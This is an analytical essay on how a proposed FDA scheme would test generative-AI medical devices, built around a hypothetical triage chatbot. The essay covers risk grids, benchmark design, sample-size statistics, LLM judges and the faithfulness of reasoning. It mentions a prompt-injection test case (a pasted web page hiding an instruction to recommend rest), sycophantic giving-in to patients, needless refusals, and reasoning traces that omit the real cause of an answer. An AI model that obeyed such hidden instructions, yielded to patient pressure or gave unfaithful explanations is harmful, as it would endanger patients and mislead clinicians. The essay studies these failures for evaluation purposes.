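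Under such a scheme, the triage assistant would take an exam and then advise patients while a clinician checked its answers. If it did well, it would work with less supervision, be re-examined periodically, and have a record that anyone could look up.

The argument for examining and licensing an AI system like a doctor is that medicine has long certified people who will face cases no examiner imagined. Licensing boards do not require a new doctor to prove herself on every possible case. Examiners sample her knowledge, senior colleagues watch her work, and she gains independence as they gain confidence in her. If an LLM's task is as open-ended as a doctor's, the same method should suit it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that good answers on the sampled cases predict good answers on the rest.

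The FDA would examine AI systems somewhat as doctors are examined, but it would not give them the equivalent of a medical licence. In the United States, a state medical licence lets its holder practise medicine in general, whereas an FDA authorisation would still cover one product for one intended use. Even so, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports unease among some legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Public reporting of the scores may also have been dropped, as neither Innolitics nor Hall Render mentions any plan for it.

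### Where the triage assistant sits on the risk grid

The amount of evidence a maker needs would depend on where its product falls on the FDA's two-axis grid. The horizontal axis has four positions: software can give non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease; direct someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone. The vertical axis grades the harm that would result from relying on a wrong output.

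Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, even though both only provide information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The triage assistant directs action, and a wrong answer can kill, so it belongs near the top of the second column. "You can stay at home" is as directive as "go now". Softer wording would not help much, because the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". The agency would also consider how a whole conversation is likely to go. A patient might start by asking what heartburn feels like,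 and six messages later the assistant might tell her that her own pain sounds like heartburn.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is easier to follow with the probability split in two. For one patient,

expected harm = *e* × *a* × *h*,

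where *e* is the probability that the output is wrong, *a* is the probability that someone acts on a wrong output before anyone corrects it, and *h* is the average harm that then follows. The grid deals with *a* and *h*. It contains no information about *e*, which has to come from testing, so two assistants can occupy the same square while one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other.

The FDA is considering whether to rank patient-facing functions as riskier because patients are less able to judge an output. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to any such presumption. It points out that a tool collecting information for a later appointment leaves a doctor time to correct mistakes, while one recommending an immediate change of medication does not. In terms of the formula, the Chamber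 wants the FDA to assess *a* for each product rather than infer it from whether the user is a patient. That seems right, but it doesn't help the triage assistant, since nobody checks its advice before a patient decides to stay in bed.

A larger gap, according to Covington, is that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region of the grid requires or how the regions correspond to the three legal classes of device. The Chamber adds that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that companies would design around abrupt lines on the grid. For example, the maker of the triage assistant could replace "stay at home" with "most people with these symptoms recover at home" if that moved the product one column to the left, even though a frightened patient would probably take both sentences the same way.

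### The ten parts of the examination

The FDA calls the examination benchmarking. Testers would run many cases through the product as patients will use it, without involving patients. The paper lists ten elements in four groups, and testers would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk. The table's first two columns follow Innolitics' account, and the last gives hypothetical tests for the triage assistant.

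| Element | What the FDA would have testers examine | A test for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: recognising emergencies | How soon the system escalates as a case develops; false reassurance; errors in both directions | A man first mentions his aching jaw in his fourth message |
| Safety: staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drift in long conversations; needless refusals | A patient pastes in a web page with a hidden instruction to recommend rest |
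| Safety: calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | The symptoms fit both a pulled muscle and a clot in the lung |
| Clinical proficiency: knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations | A woman with diabetes has a heart attack without chest pain |
| Clinical proficiency: gathering information | Follow-up questions, a complete list of possible causes, premature conclusions | The whole message is "my stomach hurts" |
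| Clinical proficiency: quantities | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | A parent reports a temperature of 102 and gives no unit |
| Clinical proficiency: communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust in automation | A patient who reads with difficulty has to explain the advice back |
| Generalizability: robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of the input, long conversations | Testers send one message 20 times, then list its symptoms in reverse |
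| Generalizability: subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels | Speakers from Mexico and Puerto Rico describe the same illness in Spanish |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, consulting a human before an irreversible step | None, unless the assistant can also book an ambulance |

The list sensibly counts over-escalation and needless refusal as failures, so a maker cannot pass by building an overcautious product. Otherwise, an assistant could avoid under-triage by sending everyone to hospital, and avoid being tricked by refusing every awkward message.

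The second element covers misleading and hostile inputs. Robustness covers repeated runs, which would have revealed the inconsistent answers that Kirschner and colleagues found in Prof. Valmed.

Languages are covered less thoroughly. Dialects and accents are variations within a language, and nothing in Innolitics' account requires a separate result for each language a product offers. An FDA reviewer could presumably ask for Swahili results under demographics, but a maker that had tested only several varieties of English would still have something to enter under subgroups.

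There is also no element for faithfulness, meaning whether the assistant's written reasoning influenced its advice. The tests for premature conclusions and missing causes come closest to examining reasoning, but they check whether the assistant considered the relevant possibilities, which it could do in a trace that had no effect on the advice.

### Who sets the pass mark?

The FDA has proposed no pass mark for any of the ten elements. According to Hall Render, each maker would set its own acceptance criteria before testing, along with the tests' scope, the scoring rules and the expert graders. Announcing the criteria in advance stops a maker from lowering the mark after seeing the scores, but the maker could still choose a low mark at the start. Only an FDA reviewer could object, and the reviewer would have no published standard to cite.

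A device's acceptance criteria normally come from its design inputs, the written requirements its developers set out to meet. Lenz finds no discussion in the paper of how to write such requirements for a product with varied outputs, and suggests that the FDA should have dealt with this before turning to risk and assessment. The requirement for an infusion pump might be a flow rate with a tolerance, but for the triage assistant someone has to decide how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to catch one heart attack in time, and testing cannot settle that.

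The FDA is considering comparisons with clinicians, which would give a relative score. Matching the median clinician is a lower standard than it may sound, because about half of all clinicians are better. Under any standard, each element would need its own score, because a product that scored 99% for knowledge and 61% for recognising emergencies would be dangerous despite averaging 80%.

The graders, at least, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer, even when they are LLMs. The FDA also asks whether qualified outside bodies could run parts of the assessment and look after the test data, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as open to replacing each company's separate test set with a common exam, so that reviewers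 could compare scores between products.

A common exam needs someone to keep its questions secret. The FDA names three defects of public benchmarks: contamination, where test cases end up in a model's training data; saturation, where so many systems score near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them; and cases that don't represent real patients. Secrecy would address contamination, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the exam is any good.

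### Why a pass says more about a doctor

A medical exam tests a tiny part of medicine, but it can still indicate how a doctor will practise because human abilities are correlated. A candidate who can list the causes of chest pain has usually spent years in lectures and on wards. She can also read a misspelt sentence, remember what a patient told her two minutes ago and give the same answer from one day to the next. Medical boards hardly need to test these abilities, since almost nobody without them reaches the exam.

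An LLM learns differently from a doctor, and it may have one ability without others that usually accompany it in people. The four models that Bena and colleagues tested changed their choices when the same options appeared in a different order. The chatbot in Ruani's case suggested sodium bromide as a replacement for table salt, a mistake one would not expect from someone who knew enough chemistry to name the compound. These were not the strongest models of December 2026, and the current ones may well be more reliable. But an examiner would have to show that for each product and could not assume it from a high score on medical knowledge.

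The FDA's list seems to allow for this. The proposed exam is most useful where it differs most from the exam for doctors. No medical board asks a candidate the same question 20 times, shuffles the symptoms, or hides an instruction in the patient's notes.

An AI assistant that passes separate tests of separate abilities may still fail when a case requires several of them at once. Suppose it passes on Swahili, on pregnancy and on emotional manipulation. A frightened pregnant woman who writes in Swahili is probably in good hands if the assistant's abilities tend to go together, but otherwise the three passes are little evidence of how well it would handle her case. Three languages, four styles of message, five groups of patients and 20 emergencies make 1,200 combinations, and any plausible exam would include few or no cases for many of them.

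Doctors' exams also have support from the rest of the profession, because a doctor can usually tell when a case is beyond her ability and refers the patient to someone else. Calibration and deferral are therefore perhaps the most important of the ten elements, since an assistant that recognises unfamiliar cases needs less testing on them. One doctor's blind spot also harms only her own patients, whereas an assistant that misses heart attacks that women describe as exhaustion will miss them in every such woman who uses it.

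Software also has advantages as a candidate. A doctor's exam lasts a few days at most, while a program can answer tens of thousands of cases and retake the whole exam after every change. If all copies share a blind spot, one test can find it and one update can fix it. A larger exam can therefore partly make up for the fact that a program's answer to one case is weaker evidence of how it will answer the others than a doctor's would be. The required size is a matter of arithmetic, but the FDA has not specified the numbers.

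The analogy with doctors therefore supports testing an AI system on a sample of cases and then supervising it, but it does not justify inferring from a good score in one area that the system will do well in an area nobody tested. Short exams are acceptable for doctors because examiners can make that inference about them.

### Five ways to confirm the result in the clinic

If an exam predicts less about a model than about a doctor, the checks that follow the exam matter more. The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not fully establish how a product will perform in clinical use. It describes five forms of "clinical confirmation", which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

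1. *Retrospective evaluation.* The maker runs the product on inputs from past patients and may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. *Shadow deployment.* The product runs in a live service, and staff record its outputs without letting them affect anyone's care.
3. *Standardized patient interactions.* Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools.
4. *Clinician adjudication.* Clinicians judge real cases, in some designs without knowing where an answer came from.
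5. *Prospective study.* Researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The cheaper forms of testing cannot fully examine how the triage assistant questions patients. If the assistant is tested on old patient messages and asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the test must either stop there or continue with a made-up answer. In shadow deployment, the assistant can read what a patient tells the nurse but cannot steer the conversation.

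Actors can answer questions, and the same actor could play one case three times, once calmly, once in a panic and once insisting that it is only indigestion. Native speakers could do this in all three languages. The third form, which uses actors, may therefore reveal more than the fourth about how a system handles misleading inputs, although it ranks lower. Its weakness is that the actor knows the diagnosis and, unlike a real patient, has learned the symptoms from a script.

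Only a prospective study shows what patients do with the advice. Some will ignore "go now", and others will take "you can stay at home" as permission to ignore a pain that gets worse overnight. Neither would show up as an error in a test of the assistant's answers.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens benchmarking to board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice. The second comparison overstates what the early forms of clinical confirmation involve. A product that has only answered old messages has taken another exam with more realistic questions, not practised under supervision. The FDA stresses that it might not require a prospective study in every case, and Arnold & Porter note that it wants advice on how makers should select and justify their approach. Depending on what the FDA decides, a product could reach patients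 without any supervised practice.

### Supervised practice with real patients

Utah already lets an AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal repeats a choice a doctor has already made, so a first prescription would be a harder test of supervised practice. Suppose a state let an AI prescribe topical acne treatments from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

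This would resemble a doctor's early career more than anything on the FDA's list does, because the AI would treat real patients and, during the first stage, somebody could stop its mistakes. On the FDA's grid, the product would start under supervision and move towards full autonomy but stay low on the consequences axis.

The stages in this example depend only on the number of patients. A senior doctor supervising a junior one also considers how the work has gone, and may let her handle sore throats alone long before chest pain. Fixed numbers are easier to enforce, and they protect the public from a hurried supervisor. But the numbers here are so small that a serious mistake the AI makes once in a thousand patients would more likely than not be absent from the first 500.

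The same scheme would be much harder to apply to the triage assistant. If one user in 50 has an emergency, the first 100 patients would include about two of them, and the assistant would leave the strictest stage with almost no record on emergencies. Prior approval also causes delays. A prescription for acne cream can wait until the afternoon for a doctor's signature, but a patient with chest pain should not have to wait for someone to approve the advice to call an ambulance. The maker could sensibly have the assistant immediately release any advice to seek emergency care and hold only advice to stay at home for approval, but this would require a clinician on duty around the clock.

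Supervision also becomes more manageable when the AI has less to decide, as it would with the short list of acne treatments. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that Innolitics describes as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. An examiner can check a fixed protocol line by line, then concentrate on whether the conversation gives the protocol the right facts. However, according to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the precedent is limited.

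### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), counts more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device firms among the commenters.

The Chamber of Commerce objects most directly to the analogy. It opposes claims of general "competency" and wants tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use, such as gathering information, recognising when to escalate and responding as new facts emerge. It wants the results to identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber speaks for device makers and foundation model companies, which have an interest in narrower exams. Its list of tasks overlaps heavily with the FDA's elements, so the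 disagreement is partly about the word "competency". But if the triage assistant passed a "competency assessment", its maker would surely advertise it, and patients would take it to mean that the assistant is competent in general.

The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards. They know the products best, and an agency that wrote the exam alone might write a poor one. But they would be helping to write an exam that their own members must pass, so it would matter even more that the graders were independent.

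*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Lenz's reading of the 2026 paper partly supports AdvaMed. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out to show that a product meets its specification and serves its users. The radiologists could reply that a maker can't verify a product against a specification that nobody knows how to write.

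Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. A patient deciding whether to trust the triage assistant cannot inspect the model or repeat the exam, so a public record of its scores and failures would be more useful to her than to a hospital with its own testers.

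The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for oversight in proportion to risk that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position few of the other parties would reject. Provider groups have been more direct and are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies, not doctors, responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

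They have a good case, since a family doctor has no means of testing an LLM. The maker's knowledge is also limited, because it rents the foundation model from another company and may not know that a clinic has started offering the assistant to patients whose Swahili differs from that of the test cases. When a licensed doctor misses a heart attack, the patient can sue her and the board can take her licence. Withdrawing a licence from software punishes nobody unless the rules also name the company or hospital responsible for it.

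## How many test cases would a safety claim need?

The FDA has not said how many cases its proposed examination would contain, but anyone can calculate a minimum once a maker states the failure rate it wants to claim.

Suppose the maker of the triage assistant wants to claim that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. The maker draws *n* emergency cases at random, each with an agreed right answer ("go now"), and the assistant gets every one right. Its true miss rate *p* is probably not zero, but a high *p* would make a perfect score unlikely, and the maker can calculate how unlikely.

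The assistant passes one random case with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Let *U* be the miss rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were above *U*, the maker would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of seeing a perfect score. It can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below *U*. For more than about 30 cases, *U* is close to 3/*n*, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three.

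Medical researchers have long used this bound. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, apply it to small trials of new treatments. Up to 31% of patients who take the cancer drug cisplatin at a certain dose permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, investigators can be 90% confident that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate. The same formula requires many more test cases for the assistant.

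| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases the assistant must pass without a miss |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 in each of three languages | 4,093 per language, 12,279 in all |

The last row needs more than 2,995 cases per language because the maker makes three claims at once, one for each language. If each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep that overall chance to at most 5%, the maker allows each claim a third of it and replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.0167.

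All these cases are emergencies. If one user in 50 has an emergency, the maker would have to go through about 150,000 users' messages to find 2,995 emergencies.

The formula also shows that a short period of supervised practice can establish little. In the acne example, 100 flawless prescriptions would rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out only those above about 0.6%. If the triage assistant correctly handled the two emergencies expected among its first 100 users, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%.

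A good assistant can also fail such a test. If its true miss rate were one in 2,000, half the claimed rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. A sensible maker would therefore allow for a miss or two and test more cases, about 4,740 if it allows one. It has to choose the plan beforehand, because switching from the shorter test to the longer one after a miss would give it two chances to pass.

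### Cases that count for less than one

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and test writers often save time by making them alike. They might write 300 cases and produce ten versions of each, changing the patient's age and a few words. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. It divides the number of cases by

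1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of versions in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 2,995 cases are then worth about 1,580, and the maker needs roughly 5,700. This is an approximation, as Kaur notes. There is a further difficulty: a flawless run contains no failures to compare, so the maker can't estimate *ρ* from it and has to take the figure from some other test.

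Running the same case several times has a similar effect on the count. Five runs of 600 cases produce 3,000 answers, but if the assistant makes the same mistakes every time, the answers count as only 600 cases, which gives a bound of one in 200.

But models often answer the same case differently from one run to the next. Between August and December 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues ran six models three times on each of 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital (*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, 2026). Based on two emergency physicians' ratings, 44 of the 972 answers were dangerous. These came from 34 model-case pairs, and in 31 of them the model avoided the dangerous advice in at least one other run. GPT-5.1 gave dangerous advice on 12 cases, but only in one of the three runs each time, so a tester who ran every case once would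 have found about four of the 12. The two physicians agreed only moderately, so some of the variation may come from the ratings.

With enough cases, one run per case still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show which cases the assistant handles safely. A maker also has to say which of the two rates it is reporting. Kaur's example is the published safety report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful one. It did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which would give the rate users would experience.

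Rare emergencies cause a different problem, because a random sample may not include them. Suppose a condition accounts for one in 5,000 emergencies. A random sample of 2,995 emergencies would more likely than not include none with that condition. Even if the assistant told every patient with the condition to stay at home, the maker's claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 could still be true.

Failures seem to cluster by disease. Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, wrote 42 fictional cases and gave each one to three models from 2025. The panel judged 17 of the 126 treatment plans unsafe. Eight of the 17 concerned acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to an arm or leg. Only five of the 42 cases described this condition, so about half of the 15 plans for it were unsafe, compared with one plan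 in 30 for diseases of the aorta. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but if the surgeons had left them out, the overall share of unsafe plans would have dropped from 13% to 8%.

The remedy is to set a quota of test cases for each important condition. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar practice in drug safety, where specialists apply the rule of three separately to age groups or to men and women. This takes many cases. To claim fewer than one miss in 100 for each of 20 emergencies, with joint 95% confidence, the maker would need 597 cases of each without a miss, or 11,940 in total, and would have to repeat the tests in each language.

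### Leaked and worn-out benchmarks

Public benchmarks can provide weaker evidence than their size suggests if some of their cases have leaked into the model's training data. A model that has memorised a case will pass it, whatever it would do with a new patient. If 30% of the 2,995 cases had leaked, the remaining 2,100 or so would support a claim of only one in 700. The maker of the triage assistant rents its model, so it probably can't find out what share has leaked.

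Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking cases from hospital records, and 53 of their 54 had never appeared online. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep private test sets and control access to them.

Benchmarks also become less useful once they are saturated, because the remaining differences between models are too small for them to measure. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The eight safety benchmarks in Kaur's audit have between 250 and 2,100 cases. They are mostly collections of harmful requests, not medical cases, but the arithmetic is the same. A saturated benchmark can still support a bound on one model's failure rate if its cases are about as hard as those of real patients.

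A perfect score puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for cases like those in the test. If patients write differently, adding more test cases of the same kind does not help. Kaur compared two of the benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages.

### LLM judges

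A clinician who spent five minutes on each would need about 2,500 hours to grade 29,956 answers. Most developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against a written scoring guide. To validate the judge, clinicians grade a sample of the same answers, and researchers compare the two sets of grades.

The results can look very good. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The researchers work for or with Spring Health, the company behind the test. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges came within one point of a clinician's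 triage score 84% of the time, while pairs of clinicians came that close to each other 70% of the time.

Judges can agree closely with physicians overall and still have serious gaps. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) studied whether models give in to patients who demand unnecessary treatment. Three judges voting together matched two physicians almost perfectly on whether the model gave in. But one physician thought the model had avoided the issue in 5% of the 95 conversations, and the other thought so in 11%, while the judges never chose that label. *AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

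Judges also don't all err in the same direction. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge gave the top grade to 61 of 88 conversations, while medically trained annotators gave it to 42. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, found a judge that was too strict. He tested an instruction that tells models to list the missing evidence and withhold a diagnosis if there isn't enough. According to the main judge, the instruction cut overconfident, unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge read the same answers and found a reduction of only 13.1 percentage points. Three physicians then reviewed samples of the answers. The main judge had flagged all of the few answers they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe.

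If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags and *t* the share of safe answers that it passes. The share it flags overall is

*f* = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect screening tests. The paper also widens the confidence interval because *s* and *t* are estimated from a limited number of human grades. In one of its examples, about 200 human-graded answers narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be narrow enough for comparing chatbots, but it is 100 times the miss rate that the triage assistant's maker wants to claim.

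The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the human-graded sample as on the full test. Afrasyab's figures suggest that this assumption can fail. If the judge had wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers across the full test and caught every unsafe one, it would have flagged at least 45% of all answers, but the reported total was 24.7%.

For a claim of zero failures, *s* matters most. Suppose the assistant gives three unsafe answers in 3,000, and the judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It will flag about 32 answers on average, of which two or three are unsafe. A clinician can recheck all 32 in an afternoon, but nobody will recheck the 2,968 that passed, which may include a missed failure. Because the tester sees failures at a rate of only 0.8*p*, a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 requires 3,744 clean cases instead of 2,995.

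Even that number depends on the 80% being exact. If a judge catches all 14 unsafe answers in a test, the result supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that it catches about 80% or more. A safe assistant also produces very few unsafe answers for testing its judge, so the maker would have to write some or take them from a weaker model, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

### The argument from aircraft software

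Aerospace engineers faced the same problem with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000. They concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates.

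Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 cases without a miss, there is roughly an even chance of a miss in the next 2,995. The observer needs strong evidence from outside the test to be much more confident than that.

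A maker's safety record provides only limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If a company has used the same method on five products and all five were safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the sixth will be too. Repairing a product after a failed test doesn't establish its safety either, because a fix can introduce a new fault. If the triage assistant fails on case 2,000 and the maker retrains it, the maker has to restart the count from zero with new cases.

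Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. A triage assistant is much closer to this than to a flight computer, since a patient may use it once a year and testers can run thousands of cases overnight. But Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Supporting a claim of one miss in a million would take about three million cases without a miss, and checking them at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours of a clinician's time.

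Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), when computing had become far cheaper. They denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. When testing is cheap, they wrote, the main doubt is whether the mechanism that scores the tests can be trusted. For a medical chatbot, that mechanism is usually an LLM judge.

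Defenders of medical AI can reply that nobody expects a triage nurse to be as reliable as a flight computer. Littlewood and Strigini accepted a similar argument in 1993, observing that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. Testing against a human standard requires a manageable number of cases. If nurses missed one emergency in 50, the maker could show that its assistant did better by testing it on 149 emergencies without a miss.

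This reply is largely right, but it requires someone to have measured how often nurses miss emergencies in the same kind of case. It also depends on what the assistant replaces. A patient who would otherwise have phoned a nurse is worse off if the assistant misses more emergencies than nurses do, but one who would otherwise have had no advice might still benefit. The tolerable rate also depends on the number of users. Even aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. An assistant that advised a million emergency patients a year and missed one emergency in 1,000 would tell 1,000 patients a year to stay at home.

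### What published studies measure

A maker short of test cases would find that the published literature covers safety unevenly. Of the 247 studies in the review by Matsuoka and colleagues, 44 measured whether models avoid misinformation, 23 measured control of harmful content, 20 dealt with high-risk uses and only two dealt with privacy. The review put 93 studies under "fairness and inclusiveness", but the keywords for that category included "concise" and "comprehensive", so some of them may have measured writing style.

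The counts are also approximate because Matsuoka and colleagues had an LLM sort the results into categories and checked its work with an automated consistency test, without human raters. That test could miss errors the LLM made consistently. The counts also leave out studies in other languages than English and anything published after the January 2025 search.

Other reviews point to gaps in the methods used and the subjects covered. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that only 15.1% of medical LLM evaluations report how they handled answers that vary between runs. Wijetunga and colleagues cite a systematic review of 156 papers, only one of which concerned vascular surgery.

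Both teams' studies are careful by the standards of this field, with realistic cases and specialist graders, but are far too small to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. If a model had given no dangerous answers to Liu's 54 cases, its failure rate on such cases could still have been as high as 5.4%. For the 42 vascular cases, the rate could have been as high as 6.9%.

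## Does a certificate cover the reasoning or only the answer?

All of these calculations are based only on answers. A tester who finds no misses in 2,995 emergencies has learned how often the triage assistant gives the right advice, but not why. The maker also wants to claim that the advice is right because the assistant reasons soundly, and that claim needs a different kind of test.

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that the worst headache of her life came on within a second. The assistant sends her to hospital because, according to its reasoning trace, a migraine this severe needs an injection. The advice is right, but the reason should have been that a headache this sudden may come from a bleed around the brain. The next patient had the same sudden headache, but his eased after two paracetamol tablets. If the assistant reasons the same way about him, it will tell him to stay at home.

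Another patient describes a swollen, painful calf and adds that her sister, a nurse, thinks she should go in. The assistant also tells her to go in. In its trace, it correctly explains that she may have a clot in her leg, which could travel to her lungs. But if she had left out her sister's opinion, the assistant would have told her to rest the leg.

*Critique of impure reason* sorts the ways of evaluating medical LLMs into four groups: checking the final answer, grading the written rationale, probing the model's internal signals, and challenging the model in a dialogue. Even the developers of HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedVLM-R1, two medical models built to reason step by step, checked only the final answer, reporting accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

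In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must identify every factor that was causally important and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, though it need not list every internal computation. The calf trace fails because it omits the sister. A trace can also fail by including steps that made no difference. If a tester can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.

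### Clinicians who grade each step

The most direct test is to have clinicians read the trace and mark its steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the scoring guides for this, the oldest of which come from medical schools. One of them, IDEA, scores a trainee's written notes on the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. In the original studies, agreement between raters was between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A revised version reached 0.84, but nobody has yet shown that it is as reliable for text from an LLM.

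Grading each step can reveal problems that grading only the final answer would miss. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Rao and colleagues, who took 21 models through 29 standard cases stage by stage. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early list of possibilities, because they settled on one diagnosis too soon. This weakness is serious in triage, where the assistant has to think of the clot before anyone has done a scan. Ismail and colleagues found that models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria on a clinician-written checklist but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. A certificate that quoted the overall share of good steps could therefore be very misleading. Jiang and colleagues want a safety-critical omission to cap the whole score, however good the rest of the answer is.

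Clinicians found faults in DeepSeek R1's reasoning when they read its traces for *Medical reasoning in LLMs*. According to the *eLife* review, the model sometimes fixated on the first symptoms and ignored contradictory findings, or misused laboratory values. In some cases its trace supported one option, but it chose another.

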